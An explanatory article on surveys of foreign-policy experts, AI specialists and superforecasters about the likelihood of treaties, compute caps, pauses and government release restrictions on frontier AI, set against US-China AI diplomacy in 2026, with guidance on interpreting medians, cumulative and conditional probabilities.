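# Surveys of experts and forecasters on the likelihood of international limits on AI

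## What is being forecast, and how the forecasts are collected

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule agreed between states that restricts the development or use of AI systems. States have such rules for nuclear tests, ozone-depleting chemicals and biological weapons. In the past few years, researchers, officials and experienced forecasters have tried to predict whether and when states will agree on similar rules for AI. Some gave a number and others a word such as "unlikely". Their answers are hard to compare because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

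Most of the questions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. Nobody is proposing a treaty on spam filters.

### Binding rules, compute caps and pauses

A binding agreement, unlike a declaration or a dialogue, creates legal obligations for the states that join it. One already exists for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable a system may become, and it lets states exclude their national security activities. Anyone who asks only for the odds of "a binding agreement on AI" is therefore asking about something that has in a sense already happened.

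A compute cap is a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train or run an AI system. Large models are trained on specialised chips, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate the total number of arithmetic operations. A treaty could, for example, forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that figure in a little over three months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this threshold is not a cap, because the developer may still build the model and only takes on extra duties.

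A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to developing AI systems above some threshold, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. The best-known call for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. Neither text was binding. An international pause would require governments to impose the halt on companies in their own territory, and to trust or verify that other governments were doing the same.

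These categories overlap. A cap at the size of the largest training run so far is also a pause on anything larger, and a pause imposed by treaty is also a binding rule. A forecaster who gives low odds to "a pause" and higher odds to "a binding rule" may do so simply because a binding rule can come about in more ways.

### Why most questions name the United States and China

American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are their closest competitors. A limit that left out either country would fail to restrain the leading developers or would give their rivals an advantage. Other governments matter too, but few forecasters expect a cap or pause to hold unless both countries take part.

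The same rivalry is the usual reason for doubting that an agreement will come. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts granted that an AI catastrophe, or terrorists using AI, would hurt both countries. They thought modest steps were possible but substantial cooperation was unlikely any time soon. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both governments had praised AI's value for global competition: "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." Expert judgements on the subject are typically like this one, informed and plausible but without a probability or a date by which anyone could check them.

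### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development and wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. OpenAI then called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing news of threats and vulnerabilities. ABC News reported that these statements helped create the conditions for the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month. Both slowdowns were voluntary, the companies can reverse them, and no state took on any obligation.

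According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held a first AI dialogue during their regular trade consultations, shortly before the summit. Expectations for the summit were low, and Trump lowered them further. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's opening remarks that day instead emphasized keeping AI always under human control.

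The talks ended on 25 September with two results on AI. Citing the White House's fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government can alert the other to serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not limit it to superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what a government would have to disclose. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from growing.

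The two governments published slightly different texts, both included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, which also keeps the ordinary term "AI". Neither text commits either government to restrict anything.

Officials' plans for the November US-China dialogue also fell short of a cap or a pause. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people on the Chinese negotiating side. It listed the likely agenda as a common way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. It called for reporting deadlines and consequences for a side that failed to report. Such rules could be binding without limiting what anyone may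 build. The American agenda was similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is the closest the year's diplomacy has come to an international limit, since it would restrict a use of AI, but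 the evidence for it is Bessent's description in a television interview. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, and that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. In the same week his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

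It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri dated 24 November, still lists the session as due that month. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but says it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Writing such duties into a treaty would create a binding rule in the full sense. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

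### Who answers, and in what form

Governance researchers and policy practitioners are two of the three groups that supply most of the forecasts. Governance researchers study AI policy and institutions at universities, institutes and think tanks. They know the proposals in detail, including how inspectors might count chips. Many of them chose the field because they think limits matter, which could raise or lower their estimates. Policy practitioners work or have worked in government, diplomacy or foreign-policy institutions. They have seen how slowly ministries agree on a text, but not all of them follow AI closely.

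Generalist forecasters specialise in forecasting and take on any subject. Those who were most accurate in past tournaments are called superforecasters. To forecast an AI treaty, generalists often start with a base rate, such as how often rival powers have signed binding arms agreements and how many years the talks took, and then adjust for what is different about AI. Most of their track record comes from questions that resolved within a year or two, so it is weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2035 or 2040 will be accurate. The groups also overlap, and a former diplomat at a think tank, for example, could belong to two of them.

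Question formats vary as much as the respondents do. Opinion surveys ask people to choose from a scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely", or to give a rating. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts to rate from 0 to 100 how unified AI rules will be in 2035. These surveys are quick to fill in and can reach busy people, but nobody can score the answers afterwards, because "somewhat likely" is never exactly right or wrong.

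A forecasting panel asks its members for probabilities of defined events, often asking the same members more than once. These forecasts can be scored. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A member who said 10% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Over many questions, careful forecasters receive lower average penalties than overconfident ones.

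Open platforms and prediction markets let almost anyone take part and revise their forecast at any time. Metaculus, for instance, combines its users' forecasts into a single community prediction. On a market, traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 12%. The organisers do not choose the participants, and often no one can tell how many of them know anything about AI policy.

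### How to read the numbers

Reports of group forecasts usually give the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people put the chance of a treaty at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 60%, the median is 10%, while the average is just over 23%. The median keeps a few extreme answers from dominating, but it also hides them. In this example, it doesn't show that two of the five people think a treaty is quite possible.

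A cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at any time before a stated date. A forecast of "30% before 2035" made at the end of 2026 covers the eight years from 2027 to 2034. If the event, having not happened yet, is equally likely to happen in each year, the annual probability *r* is about 4.4%, the solution to (1 − *r*)⁸ = 0.70. At that rate, the chance before 2030 is about 12.5%. Two forecasters who say "12.5% before 2030" and "30% before 2035" may therefore hold the same view.

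Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they assume something else has happened first. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a treaty at 50% if an AI disaster occurs and 5% if none does, and the chance of a disaster at 10%. Their overall forecast for a treaty would be 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5%, or 9.5%. A headline that reported the 50% without its condition would make the forecaster's estimate look about five times as high as it is.

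Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the event has occurred. The diplomacy of 2026 shows how their wording can change the answer. Suppose a platform had asked in October whether the United States and China would "hold talks on AI" before December. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen would resolve that question as yes. If the criteria had required a formal session of the new dialogue, the answer would depend on whether one took place, which is unclear. Similarly, the September texts would count as an agreement about AI, but not as a binding agreement to limit it.

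Statements that look alike are the easiest to confuse. "Likely by 2035" contains no number, so readers supply their own. In 1951, Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's estimates office, agreed with his colleagues to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2035" may or may not include 2035. If a survey finds that 30% of experts think a treaty is likely, that figure is the share of experts who hold this view, not the probability of a treaty. The other 70% might all put the chance at 45%, or all at zero.

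A forecast of "30% before 2035" is a probability, and it can eventually be checked if the criteria are clear. A score of 30 on a scale of coherence is a rating of how unified the expert expects the rules to be, not a probability. One expert might give a score of 30 because she expects a patchwork of national laws, yet think it 80% likely that the United States and China will sign a narrow ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Another might give a score of 70 because he expects countries to copy one another's domestic laws, while putting the chance of any treaty between the two countries at 2%.

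## The Council on Foreign Relations survey of foreign-policy experts

From 30 April to 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign-policy experts what AI and its governance would look like in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, who work on technology policy at CFR, reports that most respondents expected the major countries to have competing AI rules. CFR also asked how likely a binding treaty was, but the text of the published results does not include the answers. The survey closed three months before the September summit, so respondents did not know about the dialogue and incident channel that came out of it.

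CFR wanted the answers to its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, for a set of four scenarios. These differ in how many actors will be able to build frontier AI and whether countries will share rules for it. In "Regulated Bipolarity", few actors can build it and countries share rules. In "Fragmented Multipolarity", many can build it and rules compete. Respondents therefore spent much of the survey describing the world in broad terms. Only one question was about the likelihood of a treaty, and none mentioned a compute cap or a pause.

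### Who answered

For the survey, CFR emailed its individual and corporate members, as well as members of the Council of Councils, a network it runs for foreign-policy institutes around the world. At the network's 2026 conference, some of its members split into groups to discuss four possible futures, including who would govern AI in each, according to CFR's *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026).

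The survey drew 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two. Brandt and Segal do not explain the other six. The general governance question was in the first section and the treaty questions were in the third, so about one in three respondents never answered the treaty questions.

About 232 people answered the optional personal questions in the survey's final section. Of these, 84% said they were based in North America, 5% in Europe, and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The survey therefore mostly reflects North American views of what the US and Chinese governments will do, and provides almost no evidence about what Chinese experts expect.

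The respondents were also fairly old. Of the 231 who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over, 28% were between 50 and 64, and another 28% were between 35 and 49. Only 1% were under 35. Men made up 68%.

The respondents said they knew more about diplomacy than about AI. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (deep expertise), 73% rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at 4 or 5, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI. On the AI question, 27% rated themselves at 1 or 2. More than half (55%) used large language models every day at work.

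It is hard to tell how many respondents were policy practitioners, because CFR did not ask about past jobs. The largest professional field was international relations or security studies, at 28%, followed by AI or computer science research at 17%. By employer, 33% worked in the private sector outside AI and 22% in universities or research institutions. National governments employed 12% and international organisations 4%, so about one respondent in six worked mainly for a public body at the time. But many CFR members are former officials, and a retired ambassador who now advises a bank, for example, would have been counted as a private-sector employee.

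Brandt and Segal say they wanted to capture what experts expect, and that their sample does not statistically represent any wider population. They do not report how many people received the email. Members with strong views on AI may have been more willing to reply.

### A median score of 29

The main governance question was, "By 2035, how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" Respondents answered on a slider from 0 ("all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms") to 100 ("each major country operates its own competing framework").

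Brandt and Segal reversed the scale for their charts, so that a high number means coherence. An answer of 71 on the questionnaire's slider appears in the results as 29. Readers who apply the questionnaire's scale to the charts will get the finding backwards.

On the reversed scale, the mean governance coherence score was 32 and the median was 29. More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30. Most scores clustered broadly around 30, and a few much higher scores pulled the mean above the median.

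The score of 29 is a rating, not a 29% chance of a treaty, and respondents with very different forecasts can give the same score. CFR described only the two ends of the slider and left each respondent to decide what the numbers in between meant. Suppose one respondent sees a 10% chance of a strong treaty, which she would score at 80, and a 90% chance of a patchwork, which she would score at 23. If she averages the two, she gets 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 23, or about 29. Another respondent sees a 40% chance of a weak treaty, which he would score at 35, and a 60% chance of no treaty, which he would score at 25. His average is 0.40 × 35 + 0.60 × 25, which is also 29. Someone else might score only the outcome that seems most likely.

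There is some evidence that respondents distinguished the coherence of governance from the chance of a treaty. In the second section, CFR asked how their estimates would change if countries adopted a binding international AI treaty or governance framework. More than 70% said that governance would become more coherent. If they had treated the score as the chance of a treaty, nearly all of them should have said so, because the scenario made a treaty certain. The others may have been thinking of a treaty that the major powers ignore, or one too narrow to make much difference.

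Respondents leaned the same way, with answers clustered around 30, but many were not very sure of them. CFR asked respondents to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and Brandt and Segal describe the result as "a high degree of epistemic humility". They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a fast-moving technology ten years ahead.

They disagreed far more about who will be able to build frontier AI. On that slider, 46% leaned towards concentration in two or three actors and 54% towards dozens of independent developers. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over. Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, while the other expects technical breakthroughs to make frontier models cheap.

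This disagreement does not seem to have greatly affected respondents' expectations for governance, although inspectors could watch three developers more easily than thirty. Fewer than 20% of respondents gave a coherence score of 50 or more, so even if all of them were among the 46% who expected concentration, most of that group would still have expected fragmented rules.

### The question about a treaty

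CFR came closest to asking for a treaty forecast at the start of the third section. It asked how likely it was that "a multilateral treaty or convention will be in force" by 2035. The treaty would have to impose "legally binding obligations on signatories regarding the development or deployment of frontier AI systems" and include "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting". CFR gave as a comparison the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

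The question is precise for an opinion survey. The treaty must be in force, not just signed. The verification condition makes it hard to count the Council of Europe's existing convention, whose members report on their own compliance. The question is broad in other ways. Neither the United States nor China has to join, so a treaty among European countries with its own inspectors would qualify. A treaty that required developers to test their systems before release would also qualify, even if it didn't cap or pause development.

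Unfortunately, the text of the results does not include the answers. Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, does not include them either. The coherence score is no substitute, for the reasons above, and surveys of what practitioners want are no substitute either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, for example, 85% of respondents wanted oversight to come first, but they could still think that governments will do nothing.

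Even a full breakdown of the answers would not give a probability, and "neither likely nor unlikely" may just mean that the respondent has no idea. But it would allow comparisons. Everyone saw the same words, so CFR could check whether government officials chose "unlikely" more often than AI researchers did. It could also ask its members the same question again next year to see whether the diplomacy of late 2026 had changed any minds. Scales like this one are reasonably good at showing which of two groups is more optimistic, or whether a group is becoming more so, as long as people keep using the words in roughly the same way.

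### Why a US-China deal came first

CFR next asked respondents to suppose that "a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035" and to say "which actor or coalition is most likely to have driven it". They could choose an agreement between the US and China, the European Union, the US with its close partners, a UN-led process, a coalition of Global South countries, or an initiative that companies start and governments later adopt. They could also write in an answer.

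A plurality of respondents chose the US-China agreement. The text gives no percentage, but with seven options it could be anything from about 15% to just under half. Brandt and Segal attribute this result to the two countries' technological and political weight. Respondents also expected the European Union to be an important driver, and Brandt and Segal point to its existing rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, online content and digital competition.

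A deal between two rival countries can be the first step towards a wider treaty, though the option can sound odd because the deal itself is not multilateral. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dozens of other countries signed the final text the following year.

Experts could rank the US-China route first and still think common rules very unlikely, because CFR's question was conditional. Someone who gives a binding framework a 5% chance could think it 60% likely that a US-China deal would drive any framework that did emerge, which puts the chance of a framework driven by such a deal at 3%. Another expert who puts the chance of a framework at 80% could give the same answer. Both might reason that only the US and China have the power to enforce the rules, but the pessimist would doubt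 that the two rivals will agree.

In their summary, Brandt and Segal call a US-China agreement "a dim prospect", given the state of relations between the two countries. This is their own judgement, as CFR did not ask respondents how likely such an agreement was.

Other answers suggest why respondents had so little faith in common rules. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would have kept pace with AI by 2035. A treaty depends on those institutions, because national authorities would have to license developers, inspect data centres and punish violations. Three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought that frontier labs and large technology firms would gain the most. Respondents also named regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies meant to oversee them, as one of their main worries.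 These opinions are consistent with a low coherence score, though the published figures do not show whether the most worried respondents also gave the lowest scores.

### Events that could change the rules

In the second section, CFR listed seven events and asked how far each would shift respondents' two estimates "if it occurred within the next three years". The table gives the answers for the four events for which Brandt and Segal report figures on both governance and capabilities.

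| Event | Effect on governance | Effect on who can build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international treaty or framework | Over 70%: more coherent | 43%: more concentrated |
| Serious accident or security incident | Over 70%: more coherent; 9%: minimal effect | Over 60%: more concentrated |
| US-China military conflict or acute crisis | 53%: more fragmented | 53%: more concentrated |
| Large-scale protests against AI | 44%: more coherent; 35%: minimal effect | 22%: more concentrated; 25%: more diffuse; 54%: minimal effect |

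The other three events were the release of an open-source model as good as the leading ones, the nationalisation of a leading lab, and a group of Global South countries training frontier models on shared computing infrastructure. Brandt and Segal report only the expected effects of these events on capabilities. More than 60% of respondents thought nationalisation would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% thought an open-source release or a Global South coalition would spread them.

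These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities that the events will happen, and they give little information about the size of the effect. A respondent who would raise his coherence score from 20 to 30 after an accident counts toward the 70%, even though he would still expect fragmented rules.

Brandt and Segal's two articles describe the accident result differently. According to the full results, more than 70% of respondents believe a serious accident would push governance towards coherence. According to the summary, more than 70% say an accident is the "most likely trigger for change". The questionnaire supports the full results, because respondents rated each event separately and CFR did not ask them to pick the most likely trigger. A binding treaty also scored above 70%, which would be impossible if each respondent had picked a single most likely trigger.

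The distinction matters when the survey is cited as evidence that only a crisis will produce rules. A respondent could be certain that a disaster would bring governments together and still put the chance of a disaster in the next three years at 2%. Protests require no disaster, and 44% of respondents thought they would also lead to more coherent rules. About a fifth seem to have expected protests to fragment governance further, perhaps because governments would respond to their own voters in different ways.

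Only just over half of respondents thought that a clash between the United States and China would fragment governance. Brandt and Segal add that open conflict would probably speed up the development of AI and put a bilateral agreement out of reach. That is plausible for a war, but CFR's wording also covered an "acute crisis", and crises sometimes have the opposite effect. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Respondents with that history in mind could reasonably have answered differently from those imagining a war over Taiwan.

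### Would a treaty keep others out?

Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate AI capabilities. They suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear weapons and pictured a treaty meant to limit the number of countries and labs at the frontier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar in that it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all its other members from having such weapons.

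Whether an AI treaty would have this effect depends on what it contains. A treaty that allowed only licensed developers to train frontier models would protect the existing leaders' position if they got the licences. A compute cap that applied equally to everyone could weaken their position, since they would have to stop at the cap while others caught up. CFR's wording, "a binding international AI treaty or governance framework", covers both. The 43% and the remaining 57% may have disagreed about the effects of a treaty or just pictured different treaties.

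More than 70% of respondents expected a treaty to bring more coherence (common rules) and 43% expected more concentration (fewer developers), so at least 13% must have expected both, a future CFR calls Regulated Bipolarity. A country that hopes to build its own frontier AI would have good reason to stay out of such a treaty. If many respondents reasoned this way, that would help explain why so few expected all major countries to share the same rules.

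### The Atlantic Council's survey on 2036

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveys its own network of experts every year about the decade ahead. *Welcome to 2036*, by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, reported the latest results in February 2026. In that survey, 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners responded between 14 November and 5 December 2025.

The respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey for *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) were more international than CFR's. They came from 72 countries by citizenship, but 231 were Americans and only one was a citizen of China. About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50.

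None of the survey's ten main findings concerns an AI treaty or other international rules for AI, and neither does any question in the full list in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2024* (2024). In the closest question, respondents choose the field in which they expect "the greatest expansion of global cooperation" over the next ten years. In the latest survey, 20% chose technology governance, 19% chose climate change and 4% chose nuclear non-proliferation.

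Two years earlier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, about 14% had chosen technology governance and 49% climate change. So technology governance overtook climate change mainly because far fewer respondents chose climate change. The question also does not measure how much cooperation people expect. A respondent who foresees almost no progress in any field still has to choose one, and may choose technology because the others look worse. Technology governance also covers much more than AI, and cooperation need not involve binding rules.

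In the earlier survey, 24% of respondents under 50 chose technology governance, compared with 9% of older respondents. Most of the CFR respondents who gave their age were also over 50. If younger experts are also more hopeful about AI rules, a younger sample might have given CFR a higher coherence score, but the Atlantic Council's question is too different from CFR's to show that it would.

The Atlantic Council's respondents were about as pessimistic about international institutions as CFR's were about AI rules. Aylward and colleagues found that 71% expected the United Nations to lose influence by 2036, while 6% expected it to gain influence. In the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035*, 75% expected the UN to become less capable of solving the problems at the core of its mission. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but neither result is encouraging for a treaty that the UN would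 negotiate or enforce.

Most respondents to the Atlantic Council's latest survey expected AI to become powerful enough to need rules. Fifty-eight percent expected artificial general intelligence by 2036, defined as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". They were more worried about relations between the great powers. Seventy percent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier, and more than 40% expected another world war. These figures come from a different sample than CFR's, so the two cannot be combined to calculate the odds of a treaty. But people who expect a war over Taiwan will find it hard to believe in an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, the route that CFR's respondents considered most promising.

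## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: experts and superforecasters asked the same questions

CFR asked about a treaty but let respondents answer only with phrases such as "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in expert forecasts, asks for probabilities and dates that it can check later. Since June 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked specialists, superforecasters and members of the American public the same questions about AI.

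In mid-2026, the panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast is about one government acting alone, not an agreement between states.

### Who sits on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. The table gives each group's size, from the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the number who answered one early survey, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

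| Group | Members at launch | Answered Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
| Policy and think tanks | 119 | 97 |
| All experts | 339 | 277 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 |
| General public | about 1,400 | 1,022 |

The policy group is the largest, with just over a third of the experts. Many of its members work at Brookings, RAND or the Carnegie Endowment, which cover policy broadly, or at smaller organizations such as GovAI that study only AI. Most would count as governance researchers. The institute's list of their main employers includes no foreign ministry or other government body, so serving officials are probably less common here than in CFR's sample, where about one respondent in six worked for a public body.

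More than half of the computer scientists and about four in five of the economists are professors. In the industry group, 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. These 20 may know more than anyone else on the panel about what the next models can do, but their employers would also bear the cost of a limit.

Most of the panel's superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. The rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record therefore comes from questions about elections, wars and diplomacy, which are more like questions about a treaty than questions about a software benchmark.

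The public group consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and were especially engaged, so it is less typical of the public than its name suggests. The institute weights the answers so that the group resembles the US population.

### How a wave works

The institute describes its surveys, which it calls waves, as monthly, though it ran nine in the panel's first year. Each wave has a theme, such as AI in science or robotics. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey.

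Panelists usually answer questions about quantities with three numbers. For example, when Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, panelists gave a middle estimate, a low figure that they thought the true share had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The median expert's middle estimate was 18% and the low figure was 9%, so this expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

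Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The experts' entries averaged 92 words, and 25% of them ran past 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters'. Institute staff then summarise the reasoning behind high and low forecasts. The institute sometimes uses the answers to write new questions. For example, it once asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations and turned the most common replies into a forecasting question for the next wave.

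Because the panel's membership is fairly stable, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same people the same question again. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of one such question, repeated in Wave 8, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale whose top level, 10, stands for a change as large as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the comparison includes only people who answered both times, these increases reflect changes of mind, not changes in the panel's membership. The same method would show whether a summit had changed anyone's forecast of a treaty.

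### When a government will restrict a release

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, so it overlapped with CFR's survey. Most of its questions concerned harm from AI, including a large AI-driven accident or attack, which the median expert thought more likely than not by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The remaining 25% in the experts' forecast covers a restriction after 2034 or no restriction.

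These cumulative probabilities imply an annual rate. The chance that no government has yet acted falls from 75% in 2028 to 50% in 2030. If the annual rate *r* is constant over those two years, then (1 − *r*)² = 0.50 / 0.75, and *r* is about 18%. From 2030 to 2034, the rate is about 16%.

The annual rate up to 2028 depends on whether experts took "by 2028" to mean the end or the beginning of that year. If they meant the end, the rate is only about 11%, and they expected a slow start. If they meant the beginning, it is about 17%, and they saw roughly the same chance in every year.

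The medians also hide disagreement. When the median date is 2030, some experts may have expected a restriction within months and others none before 2040. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in the experts' forecasts across the panel's first three waves into disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed. If two experts were certain of different years, all the variation would be disagreement, and if both gave the same wide range of years, all of it would be uncertainty. On the panel, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation and uncertainty for 49%.

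Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as evidence that AI systems had become dangerous enough to justify one. They also noted that Article 93 of the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Under that article, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Panelists who expected a later date drew the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's restraint, reasoning that governments have less need to step in if companies voluntarily hold back their most dangerous models. They also argued that governments typically regulate how a product is deployed and used rather than block its release in advance.

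That last claim has many exceptions, such as new medicines and airliners, which need official approval before sale in all three jurisdictions. But ordinary software does not, and the approval systems for physical products often followed a disaster. In 1938, the United States first required drugmakers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it, a year after a poisonous syrup killed about a hundred people. Some panelists expected AI to follow a similar course, writing in their answers about global catastrophes that smaller warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen. That is close to the view of the CFR respondents who thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent.

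The two camps disagree mainly about whether voluntary restraint leads to government action or replaces it. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman announced in September could support either view. They would not have counted as a restriction, because no government ordered them.

### Why the American directive of 12 June did not count

Two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the directive did not meet its resolution criteria, which require a government to restrict a model's release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

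The timing was enough to settle the matter. If the same directive had come before the launch, the institute would have had to decide whether national security, the usual basis for export controls, counts as "safety grounds", and whether a ban on foreign users restricts a public release when Americans can still use the model.

If the institute had asked when one of the three governments would "restrict access to an AI system", the directive would, on a plain reading, have resolved the question in June 2026. Anyone who had named 2030 would have been more than three years late, but may still prove right under the wording the institute used.

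There is a good case for the narrower wording, because restricting a release in advance takes much more preparation than suspending access to a released model. Officials have to know what the model can do before its developer launches it, which requires testers, access and legal powers. But readers can learn more about governments' willingness to intervene at all from the directive than from the question staying open.

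The directive partly supported both groups of forecasters. It showed that Washington was prepared to intervene in 2026, as the early forecasters would have expected, but it applied to the use of models already released, which is where the late forecasters thought governments would concentrate. The EU could similarly come close to meeting the question's criteria without doing so, since the Commission may well use its Article 93 powers on a model already on the market.

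### One government acting alone

No action that would resolve the Wave 9 question needs a second government's consent. The EU's rules bind 27 countries, but the Commission would apply them as a single regulator. China is not on the list, so the forecast does not cover one of the two countries that matter most for a cap or a pause.

A "yes" outcome also requires less than it would for a question about an agreement, because only one of the three governments has to act. Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently has the same chance *p* of restricting a release by 2030. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which equals 50% when *p* is about 21%. The chance that all three act is then *p*³, or a little under 1%.

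The three governments would not decide independently, because their officials look at the same models and talk to one another, and a restriction in one place would make the others more likely to follow. The chance that all three act is therefore probably well above 1%. But even if all three restricted the same model in the same week, they would have no agreement unless they had also made commitments to each other.

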